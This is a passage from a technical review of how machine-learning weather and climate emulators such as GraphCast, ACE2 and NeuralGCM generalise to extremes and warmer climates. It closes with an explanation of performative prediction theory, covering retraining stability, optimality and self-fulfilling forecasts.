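Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records as values beyond the extremes of 1979–2021 and grouped them by margin, meaning how far they went beyond the old extreme. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles, one of which had trained on data only through 2018. Scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every margin and lead time. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme records too often, while their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and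 longer lead times. Some of the gains came mainly from cases where no record was broken, so a better score does not always mean better warnings of records.

These results are strong evidence that learned weather models can forecast beyond a local record. They are less informative about how the models would perform in a much warmer climate, because a forecast for next week starts from an atmosphere that already contains the warming. A local record is also often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so a global training set may already include it.

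### Withheld cyclones and the Dubai flood

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could forecast an event that is unprecedented in one place. It could extrapolate from weaker events in the same place, or it could learn from equally strong or stronger events elsewhere that have similar dynamics, which is called translocation. Translocation is similar to using warm river basins as a proxy for a warmer future climate.

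Some of the same researchers had tested the distinction in 2025 by training versions of FourCastNet without certain tropical cyclones. A version trained without storms of categories 3 to 5 could not forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed these storms from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean. It had apparently learned something about cyclones that applied across oceans, but it needed examples of strong ones.

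The 2026 paper examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. ERA5 gives a peak of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi forecast the storm's timing and location but predicted less than 33 mm of rain, although its forecast one day ahead reached 44 mm.

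GraphCast's forecast of 50 mm for the 2024 Dubai storm did not require extrapolation beyond the rainfall in its training data, which contained many similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether the forecast depended on those storms, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the result. Its forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressure remained good.

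This is strong evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depends on what it learned elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data still contained powerful storms with their rainfall capped at 30 mm, so the model learned a false relation between storms and rain. The cyclone experiment is more convincing on this point because its researchers removed the strong storms entirely.

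Sun and colleagues also cite five of the wettest comparable storms of 2020–2023, each with a peak above 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. They attribute the low forecasts partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks' tendency to smooth fine detail. But they chose the storms by their observed rainfall, so even an ideal forecast of the average would have been too low. They also did not run a physics-based model for comparison. Like the Swiss river model that could not reproduce floods in its own training record, GraphCast may have trouble with rare events whether or not its training data included similar ones.

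### What has improved for cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested the newer ensemble models GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (used in WeatherNext 2) on 178 tropical cyclones. The storms, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025, all occurred after the relevant model's training period. For each storm, they measured how much probability a model's ensemble gave to the places the storm actually went.

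Forecasts of storm locations have clearly improved. In 2025, FGN outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that all the models reproduced well enough to compare, and an operational version of GenCast did so on 78%. In the earlier years the shares were smaller, at 68% for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3. Comparisons with older models are only approximate because the storms differ. Pangu-Weather, for example, was already better than physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall in 2020–2024, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

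Forecasts of intensity have improved less. In 2025, FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The spread of the learned ensembles also did not match their actual uncertainty. Yet both models reproduced the rise in wind as central pressure falls, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

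The weak winds may come from an error in the training data rather than a failure to generalize. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and both models forecast intensities close to ERA5's even after their developers had trained them further on ECMWF's operational analyses. A model that copies an error in its training data would make the same mistake in an unchanged climate. If that is the cause, better data should help, and there is some evidence that they do. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

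These newer tests show that learned models can forecast rare storms well. But none of the tests removed strong storms from training, so they do not show whether the newer models would also fail on category 5 storms if trained without any strong storms.

### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

A climate emulator has a harder task than a weather model because it can't start from observations of the climate it has to predict. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose testing emulators on an unfamiliar season, because this test predicted how well their small precipitation networks performed across decades in three of four regions.

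The researchers then applied the test to seven kinds of network that replace part of a conventional climate model. These networks calculate how clouds and other processes too small for the model's grid change the air and the surface below it. The researchers trained each network on one season in one region. They covered every combination of the seven kinds, four seasons, four regions and three random seeds, which took 336 networks. Testing each network on the other three seasons gave 1,008 results.

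Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues measured relative error:

$$e(i,j)=\frac{\text{error on season } j \text{ after training on season } i}{\text{error on season } j \text{ after training on season } j}$$

If a network trained on winter has an average error of 3 in summer, and one trained on summer has an average error of 2, the ratio of their errors is 1.5. The difficulty of predicting summer affects both errors, so the ratio mainly reflects the change of season between training and testing.

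For every kind of network, the ratio tended to rise with the statistical distance between the two seasons, but the relation was fairly loose, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.57 depending on how the researchers grouped the results. The ratio was sometimes below 1. For example, networks trained on September–November could do well on cloud changes in June–August, because the autumn data covered most of the summer range.

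Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalize beyond its training distribution. This claim is much broader than what they tested. They trained all 336 networks on data from a single ten-year simulation with an unchanging climate, and they did not test emulators that simulate the whole atmosphere, such as ACE2. They also trained each network on only one season, which no developer would do in practice. A network trained only on winter may fail in summer even if one trained on the whole year would perform well in a warmer summer.

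They also did not check whether the seasonal test predicts how well these seven kinds of network perform under climate change. They could not have done so with the same data, because the simulation contained no climate change.

Testing a model across seasons also has the same weakness as using warm regions to stand in for global warming, because sunlight rises along with temperature. A model that wrongly relies on temperature, as in the two-input evaporation example, would pass a seasonal test and fail only when temperature rose and sunlight did not. Failing a seasonal test is therefore a useful warning, but passing one is weaker evidence that a model is safe to use in a warmer climate.

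### Building a model from familiar parts

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose compositional generalization as the remedy, which is the ability to handle new situations by combining familiar parts. For example, a warmer climate may bring new mixtures of clear and cloudy skies, while sunlight passes through each kind of sky much as before.

They tested the idea on two quantities: the sunlight absorbed at the surface and the heat radiation that the atmosphere sends down to it. They began with a simple physical model that has separate equations for clear and cloudy conditions and only 38 adjustable parameters. They then replaced the equations with small neural networks, one for each condition and quantity. In simplified form, the prediction for one quantity is

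$$\hat{y}=w_{\text{clear}}\,f_{\text{clear}}(x_{\text{clear}})+w_{\text{cloudy}}\,f_{\text{cloudy}}(x_{\text{cloudy}})$$

where each f is a network and the weights w determine how much each one contributes. Each network receives only the inputs that matter for its own condition. This prevents it from relying on some other variable that happened to follow the seasons in the training data, much as removing temperature from the evaporation example would have prevented the error there.

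Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained the models on June–August and tested them on every season, repeating this with ten random seeds. The physical model lost the least accuracy as the seasons changed, but it was the least accurate on June–August. The compositional network lost less accuracy than an ordinary network or the Squeezeformer, which won a public competition on the same data. It was also much more accurate than the physical model on June–August.

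This result is promising, but the problem suits the method unusually well. Physicists already know that clear and cloudy skies differ and which variables affect radiation in each. The result also covers only 2 of the 308 quantities that the full emulators predict. It is much less obvious how to divide cloud and rain formation into parts that will behave the same way in a warmer climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on expert knowledge and suggest that future models might learn the divisions from data.

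### Training only on the past

Climate model simulations offer a more direct test. Because they extend to 2100, a developer can train an emulator on the simulated past and score it on the simulated future. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested three emulators this way, all of which estimate temperature and precipitation from emissions. Two were convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, which build up patterns from neighbouring points. The third was ClimaX, a larger transformer that had already been trained on a broad collection of climate simulations.

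They trained all three on data from 1850–2014 and tested them on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios for the rest of the century, one with strong emissions cuts and one with very high emissions. The table shows how much the error changed, relative to held-out data from 1850–2014, for simulations from the climate model EC-Earth3.

| Emulator | Temperature, 2015–2023 | Precipitation, 2015–2023 | Temperature, high emissions | Precipitation, high emissions |
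|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −2.90% | +2.31% | −3.92% | +7.15% |
| ConvLSTM | −3.55% | +1.92% | −4.57% | +6.74% |
| ClimaX | +4.82% | +5.18% | +8.18% | +8.44% |

ClimaX was the most accurate emulator throughout, but its errors grew most. Agana Navarro and colleagues interpret this as a tension between accuracy and stability, and suggest that ClimaX's design may make it more sensitive to new levels of emissions.

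The main problem with this conclusion is that none of the emulators worked well to begin with. Their errors ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 even on the historical data, while good emulators typically achieve 0.2 to 0.3. The larger the starting error, the smaller a given increase is in percentage terms. ClimaX's precipitation error rose from 0.793 to 0.860 in the high-emissions scenario, an increase of 0.067, or about 8%. With a starting error of 0.25, the same increase would be 27%.

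Oddly, two of the emulators predicted temperature better in the scenario with the most warming. Agana Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the strong, nearly linear link between carbon dioxide and temperature. Alternatively, the errors may have come mostly from poor training, so the unfamiliar climate had little effect on them. The experiment can't show how a well-trained emulator would respond to the same change.

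Agana Navarro and colleagues warn that tests of climate emulators can be contaminated, meaning that the model has already learned from the test data or something very similar. Developers often train emulators on simulations that include future scenarios, so a good score on the 2080s may only reflect what the emulator learned from a climate model's simulations of strong warming. The researchers excluded all future scenarios from their own training, but they could not remove what ClimaX had learned earlier from historical simulations by the same kind of climate models. They suggest that ClimaX's results may therefore be optimistic.

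Their historical baseline has a similar weakness, because they chose the held-out tenth of the data at random from the same 165 years. A held-out month can fall between two training months with almost the same emissions and climate, which makes it easier to predict than a month from a separate period.

Despite the contamination problem, Agana Navarro and colleagues recommend training future emulators on a variety of emissions scenarios. This is sensible, since an emulator trained on strong warming has to extrapolate less. Its developers would then need another source of unfamiliar data. Agana Navarro and colleagues mention, as one option, testing the emulator on a climate model built differently from those that supplied its training data.

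## Changing ocean temperature and carbon dioxide in learned climate models

Climate scientists test models of the atmosphere by warming the sea surface by the same amount everywhere, usually 2 or 4 °C, leaving carbon dioxide unchanged, and comparing the simulated climate with an ordinary run. The test resembles adding 4 °C to a river model's weather. Scientists have used it for decades because it is easy to set up, the atmosphere settles quickly, and physical theory explains the main results.

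For a learned model, the test also separates ocean temperature from carbon dioxide, two inputs that rose together in the historical record, much like temperature and sunlight in the evaporation example.

Real oceans don't warm uniformly, and *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) points out that nobody knows the true response to uniform warming. The expected response comes from physical models, so it is most reliable where those models agree and theory explains why.

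Physical models consistently predict that land will warm more than the sea. When moist air rises over a warmer ocean, more vapour condenses and releases more heat, so the air several kilometres up warms more than the sea surface does. Winds spread this warmth over the continents. In dry air, temperature falls with height at a nearly constant rate, so dry land has to warm about as much as the air high above it. Physical models also consistently predict that global precipitation will increase by about 3% per degree of warming, and that a warmer Earth will lose more energy to space.

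### Three learned models with a warmer ocean

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, compared three learned models with AM4, a physical model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. They warmed the sea surface by 2 °C rather than 4 °C to stay closer to the training data, and ran each model for ten years.

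ACE2 received the same carbon dioxide level in both runs. NVIDIA's cBottle (Climate in a Bottle) generates the weather for a given hour directly from ocean temperatures, without using the previous hour's weather. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that uses the equations of motion to calculate how air flows around the globe and neural networks for the other processes, including clouds, rain and radiation.

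The developers trained all three models mainly on ERA5. All three reproduced most features of today's climate reasonably well, but their responses to a warmer ocean were much less alike.

| Model | Extra warming over land | Extra warming high above the tropics | Heaviest tropical rain, per °C | Net energy loss to space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM4 (physical) | yes | yes | +4.6% | rises |
| NeuralGCM | yes | yes | +3.8% | no output |
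| ACE2 | no, some land cools | no | +3.1% | rises much less than in AM4 |
| cBottle | no | no | +4.5% | falls |

The models succeeded most clearly on precipitation. When the ocean warmed, all three increased total global precipitation by about as much as AM4, and ACE2 and NeuralGCM made wet regions wetter and dry ones drier, as physical models do. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn these responses from today's weather. Warm air can hold more vapour than cool air, and tropical rain becomes much heavier once a column of air contains more than about 50 mm of water as vapour. The models could therefore respond to the warming by using relations already in their training data.

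The correct total for global precipitation partly hides two errors that offset each other. In a warmer climate, heavy rain should start at a higher level of vapour. The learned models generally raised this threshold too little, which tends to produce too much rain, but they also increased rain too little in the most humid air.

cBottle's energy balance is a more serious problem. When the sea warmed, the simulated Earth absorbed so much more sunlight that it gained energy overall, even though it also radiated more heat. If the ocean could respond, it would warm further, absorb still more sunlight and keep warming without limit. This didn't happen in the test because the researchers fixed the ocean's temperature, so the output looked stable.

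This fault did not appear in a milder test. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean, cBottle lost energy to space, as it should. The training data include El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that resembles these patches, but not uniform warming.

### What the equations of motion fix

NeuralGCM came closest to AM4, and Zhang and Merlis attribute much of this to its equations of motion. These equations make winds and temperatures change together in a physically consistent way, which may explain why NeuralGCM warmed the land correctly. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the three models also differ in their inputs and training. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* that some learned models without such equations also respond more realistically to a warmer ocean than a recent version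 of ACE2.

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) compared NeuralGCM with seven physical models under stronger warming. In the physical models, air near the surface warmed by 1.05 °C for each degree of ocean warming. In 36-year runs of NeuralGCM, it warmed by 0.97 °C per degree when the ocean was 2 °C warmer, but by only 0.75 °C per degree when it was 4 °C warmer. The decline was smaller in one-year runs, from 0.94 to 0.89. Precipitation in NeuralGCM increased by about 4% per degree at both levels of warming, slightly more than the 3.4% in the physical models.

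NeuralGCM's largest errors were in the tropical stratosphere, the layer above the one where most weather occurs, which it cooled far more than the physical models did. Chen and colleagues think it learned this from historical data. The real stratosphere has cooled in recent decades while the surface warmed, mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone declined. NeuralGCM receives neither as an input, but their effects are still in its training data, so it could learn to associate a warm ocean with a cold stratosphere.

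The equations of motion did not prevent this error. Chen and colleagues traced most of the tropical cooling to air that rose too strongly and cooled as it expanded. The winds were also wrong in places. The Southern Hemisphere's belt of westerly winds moved 0.64° of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, whereas in the physical models it moved 0.38° towards the pole.

### How ACE2 used carbon dioxide

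*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, reported its problem with separate inputs. The team trained one version on ERA5 and another on simulations from SHiELD, a physical model. Both reproduced the warming since 1940 when given the observed ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide levels.

They then gave the SHiELD version the same warming ocean but kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level. The stratosphere stopped cooling, which is correct. But much of the warming near the surface also disappeared, mostly over high-latitude land, which the warming ocean should have warmed anyway.

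*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes carbon dioxide in a learned climate model as a clock. The yearly average of carbon dioxide rises steadily, so it indicates the approximate year and therefore how warm the land should be. Ocean temperature is a noisier guide because its trend is small compared with its changes between seasons and years.

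ACE2 may have cooled some land when the ocean warmed because it learned a slightly negative effect of ocean temperature over land and too large an effect of carbon dioxide. A model can still fit the historical record with these two errors because they offset each other.

### A wider range of climates was not enough

ACE2's developers next trained it on much warmer climates. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, connected it to a slab ocean, a simplified ocean consisting of one well-mixed layer of water. The layer's temperature T changes according to

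$$\rho\,C\,h\,\frac{dT}{dt}=F+Q$$

where ρ is the density of water, C its heat capacity per kilogram, h the layer's depth, F the heat arriving from the atmosphere and Q the heat that currents bring in. A layer 50 m deep that receives an extra 8 watts per square metre warms by about 1.3 °C in the first year, so the ocean takes years to adjust to a large change.

ACE2-SOM was trained on SHiELD simulations at one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level, after the climate had settled. It simulated the settled climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data, very well. Its error was 74% smaller for average surface temperature and 70% smaller for precipitation than that of SHiELD run on a coarser grid.

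ACE2-SOM failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled all at once. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms gradually along with the ocean. In ACE2-SOM, the lower atmosphere reached its final climate for quadrupled carbon dioxide in about 90 days, while the ocean below had barely warmed. The atmosphere gained far more energy than entered it from above and below. ACE2-SOM had apparently learned which climate goes with each level of carbon dioxide, but not how the atmosphere moves from one climate to another.

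Clark and colleagues confirmed this by changing carbon dioxide while holding the rest of the atmosphere and the surface fixed. The infrared radiation emitted by the surface depends on the surface's temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but in ACE2-SOM it changed. ACE2-SOM predicted the sunlight reflected to space nearly correctly, but only by luck, since copies trained with other random seeds got it wrong.

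The slab ocean's warming also looked realistic because several errors largely cancelled out. ACE2-SOM overestimated the infrared radiation reaching the sea, while errors in sunlight, evaporation and the sea's own radiation had the opposite effect.

Training on more levels of carbon dioxide did not help. Clark and colleagues trained other copies on a simulation in which carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, covering every level between one and four times the starting value. These copies behaved much like the earlier ones when carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly. Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide still rose together in the training simulation.

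### Varying carbon dioxide independently

In the 2026 paper, Clark and colleagues created the missing combinations with SHiELD. They ran nine five-year simulations in which the sea surface warmed by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days:

$$X(t)=2^{n(t)}X_0$$

The value of n is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. Carbon dioxide is twice the central level X₀ if n is 1, and half of it if n is −1. The formula uses powers of two because each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same heating effect. X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 level, with three simulations for each, so across all nine the level could be anywhere from a quarter to 16 times that of 1997. The thirty days between jumps are long enough for the stratosphere to mostly adjust.

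No real planet would vary ocean temperature and carbon dioxide independently, but that doesn't matter for training. The training data now includes warm oceans with both high and low carbon dioxide, so a model that confuses the effects of temperature and carbon dioxide makes large errors on it.

The new model, ACE2S-SHiELD+, trained on 90 years of simulated weather, at least 25% less than either ACE2-SOM (120 years) or the SHiELD version of ACE2 (about 132 years). A third of the data came from the new simulations, a third from simulations that followed observed ocean temperatures, and a third from simulations of settled climates at different carbon dioxide levels.

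Clark and colleagues also trained versions without the new simulations, replacing them with more of the other two kinds to keep the total at 90 years. Any difference between the versions therefore comes from the kind of data, not the amount.

| Test | Earlier ACE2 models | New model without random carbon dioxide | New model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean, carbon dioxide fixed at the 1979 level | surface air warms only 0.3 °C from 1980 to 2020 | reasonable near the surface, stratosphere too cold | close to SHiELD |
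| Ocean 4 °C warmer | land cools | somewhat better | typical error of 0.22 °C |
| Carbon dioxide quadrupled at once | jumps to the new climate | adjusts too fast, wrong climate after ten years | close to SHiELD |

Half of the versions also had an energy constraint. After each six-hour step, it shifts the temperature everywhere by the same amount, so that the atmosphere's total energy changes by the net energy flowing in, plus a small constant that matches an imbalance in SHiELD itself. In versions trained without the random-carbon-dioxide data, the constraint slowed the response to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but not enough. The model roughly conserved energy even without the constraint when it was trained on those data.

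Balancing the total can't correct a wrong exchange of heat with the ocean or put heat in the right place. A constraint can also create a new error. ACE2-SOM was constrained to conserve water, so when its atmosphere became moist too quickly, the constraint cut rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the decrease in SHiELD.

This is strong evidence that the correlation between ocean temperature and carbon dioxide caused most of ACE2's trouble. The new design and the mixture of ordinary data helped somewhat, but only the versions with independently varied carbon dioxide passed the harder tests. Clark and colleagues trained just two copies of each version, but the differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

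The repair enlarges the training distribution, so it provides little evidence about how the model would extrapolate beyond it. The new simulations warm the ocean by up to 5 °C, which covers most of the 4 °C test, and they include carbon dioxide well above four times the 1997 level. The model also has faults that the repair did not address. In one of four 1,000-year runs, its climate was steady for five centuries and then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years, for reasons that Clark and colleagues have not yet identified.

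### Changing the inputs instead of the data

A developer can also transform the inputs so that those from a warmer climate more closely resemble the training data. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) did this in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* for networks that, like those in the seasonal tests, calculate small-scale processes inside a climate model.

One of their inputs is specific humidity q, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its upper limit q_sat rises steeply with temperature, so a warmer climate contains values that a colder one never reaches. They replaced it with relative humidity:

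$$\mathrm{RH}=\frac{q}{q_{\mathrm{sat}}(T,p)}$$

where T is temperature and p is pressure. Near sea level, air at 25 °C can hold about 20 grams of vapour per kilogram, and air at 29 °C about 25 grams. If the warmest air in the training data is at 25 °C, a network will never have seen air with 22.5 grams. But at 29 °C this is a relative humidity of 90%, the same as 18 grams at 25 °C, which the training data may well contain.

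They replaced temperature with buoyancy, which depends on how much warmer a parcel of air rising from near the surface would be than the air around it. This difference largely determines whether storm clouds form, and it changes much less than temperature when the whole column of air warms.

In two atmospheric models, Beucler and colleagues trained networks on simulations with a sea surface 4 °C colder than today's and tested them on simulations 4 °C warmer. In a third model, the gap between training and test was 4 °C instead of 8 °C. They also trained networks on a planet covered entirely by water and tested them on one with continents. To avoid fitting the method to the test, they chose among transformations using only the change from the cold climate to today's in one model. They report that the transformed networks kept high accuracy across a wide range of climates in all three models.

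These tests were offline, meaning the network received correct inputs at every step. In a running climate model, the network's errors alter the weather it receives next and can push the model into states unfamiliar to the network. *Navigating the Noise* (2023) gives this as a reason relative humidity might also help in running models, even in an unchanged climate.

The transformation keeps inputs within a familiar range, but it doesn't solve ACE2's problem of separating the effects of two inputs that always rise together. Beucler and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of their inputs, so their tests can't show whether a network would assign it the right effect.

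To make ACE less dependent on any single input, Yermakov and colleagues masked a random selection of up to 20 of its 44 inputs at each training step, while still requiring it to predict all its outputs. They trained it on ERA5 from 1979 to 2008 without carbon dioxide as an input, so it had to infer the warming from the ocean and sea ice. In 2015–2024, the unmasked model underestimated the warming trend by 0.28 °C per decade, and the masked model underestimated it by 0.18 °C per decade. The improvement required no new simulations, but the remaining error is large, and the masked model's estimate of the total water in the atmosphere got worse.

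### The need for a simulator

The randomized training data exist only because SHiELD can simulate climates that have never occurred. Observations cover only one history, in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together, and further monitoring will not add a year with a warm ocean and a quarter of today's carbon dioxide. A developer can get the missing combinations by training on a simulator, but the emulator then inherits the simulator's errors. For example, physical models differ in how their clouds respond to warming, and an emulator of SHiELD can at best reproduce SHiELD's cloud response.

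Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE2-NEMO*, show how ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5, can fail when the ocean is free to respond. They connected ACE2 to NEMO, a full physical ocean model, and ran the pair from the 1950s to about 2020 with historical carbon dioxide levels. The global sea surface began to cool after about 1980, while it warmed in comparable physical simulations. ACE2 had reproduced the warming of those decades when it was given observed ocean temperatures, because these kept the air above the sea close to the right temperature regardless of errors in ACE2's energy balance.

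The immediate cause was that ACE2 simulated too little sunlight reaching the sea. Antonio and colleagues suspect that it responded wrongly to carbon dioxide, but note that it also receives no information about aerosols, airborne particles that affect how much sunlight gets through. Aerosol pollution changed greatly over the same decades.

ACE2S-SHiELD+ also has no inputs for aerosols, methane or nitrous oxide. Each can change independently of carbon dioxide, so an emulator for realistic emissions scenarios would need training data that separate their effects as well. Aerosols are especially difficult because they stay in the air only briefly and vary from place to place, so a single global number that changes every 30 days would not represent them. Clark and colleagues leave open how to design simulations that would produce such training data.

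## Theory of models that change what they predict

The tests of river and climate models assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. This assumption is usually reasonable for rainfall, but not for human behavior. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the modern theory to 1954 papers by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate a share p of the vote, and the candidate receives a share R(p) once the forecast is published. At p = 0, the actual share can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher. If R has no jumps, R(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1, so at least one forecast would still come true after publication. The argument does not show how to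 find such a forecast or whether it is a good one to publish.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in the paper that gave performative prediction its name. They replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that distribution:

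$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here z is an example, made up of an input and its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Since θ appears twice, a developer can lower the risk by predicting the current world better or by making the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

Most developers respond to a shift by retraining on the latest data:

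$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk.

For example, suppose a video site predicts that visitors will watch a clip for θ minutes, and displays the clip more prominently when θ is high. Visitors then watch for 10 + εθ minutes on average, where ε is the strength of the feedback. If the site minimises squared error, each retraining sets θ to the latest average:

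$$\theta_{t+1}=10+\varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

The table shows what happens if θ starts at zero.

| ε | Predictions after each retraining | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | −50, but retraining moves away from it |

The stable prediction is 10/(1 − ε), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by ε. The distance halves each time if ε is 0.5 or −0.5, but with −0.5 the prediction alternates between being above and below the stable value. If ε is 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth each time. When ε is 0.5, the site ends up predicting 20 minutes and visitors watch for 20 minutes, so a test on current data would find no bias, even though the site's own promotion of the clip causes half of that watching.

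### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the feedback is weak enough. Their condition uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other.
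- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If an example moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β. The same limit applies when θ moves by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss can have. When θ increases by one unit, the slope rises by at least γ.

Retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

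and each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, suppose the deployed parameters change by Δ. The data move by at most εΔ, so the slope of the average loss at the old minimum changes by at most βεΔ. Moving θ by one unit changes the slope by at least γ, so the new minimum is within βεΔ/γ of the old one. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining makes a smaller change than the one before.

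In the video example, the loss is (y − θ)², where y is the time a visitor actually watches. Its slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the limit on sensitivity is 1. Sensitivity ignores direction, so it is 0.5 in the first two rows of the table and 1.2 in the third. The theorem therefore covers the two cases that converge but not the one that diverges.

How often to deploy a new model also matters. In simulations, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) found that deploying after every new example generally works better when the model has a weak effect on the data, while collecting more data between deployments works better when the effect is strong.

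### A stable model may not be the best one

In the video example, the stable model is also optimal if feedback changes only the average watching time. Perdomo and colleagues give a coin-flip example where the two differ. An input X is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability of heads is

$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$$

With squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25 and 0.33 if μ and ε are both 0.2. When X = 1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

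An "optimal" model in this theory is only one whose average loss is as low as possible. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, minimising performative risk can bias predictions and push outcomes towards extremes. In the paper's one-period model, ordinary retraining did neither when feedback was positive and the system started in equilibrium, though its loss was higher. When feedback was negative, ordinary retraining had the larger side effects.

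Stable models can also perform very badly. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives the example of a shop that sets prices from recent demand. Suppose it sells 8 units at a price of 6, and each increase of 1 in the price reduces sales by 2. If the shop treats demand as fixed, it will always want a higher price as long as anyone is buying. The only stable price is 10, where nobody buys and the shop therefore expects no revenue at any price. The best price is 5, which brings in revenue of 50.

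Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is close to every optimal one if feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data. The shop's loss is linear in the price, so it isn't strongly convex and the guarantee does not apply. A developer may not notice that a stable model isn't optimal, because current data are enough to check whether it is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality requires comparing the model with others on the distributions those others would produce.

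### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards the predicted value, as when ε is positive in the video example, and self-negating if it moves the outcome away from that value, as when ε is negative.

Self-negating predictions can still be accurate. In a travel-time example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, rain would add w minutes to a trip, but a longer forecast discourages drivers and reduces the delay. If w is 15 and each predicted minute of delay removes half a minute, the stable model predicts a 10-minute delay, which is exactly right because the forecast removes 5 of the 15 minutes. This model is also performatively optimal.

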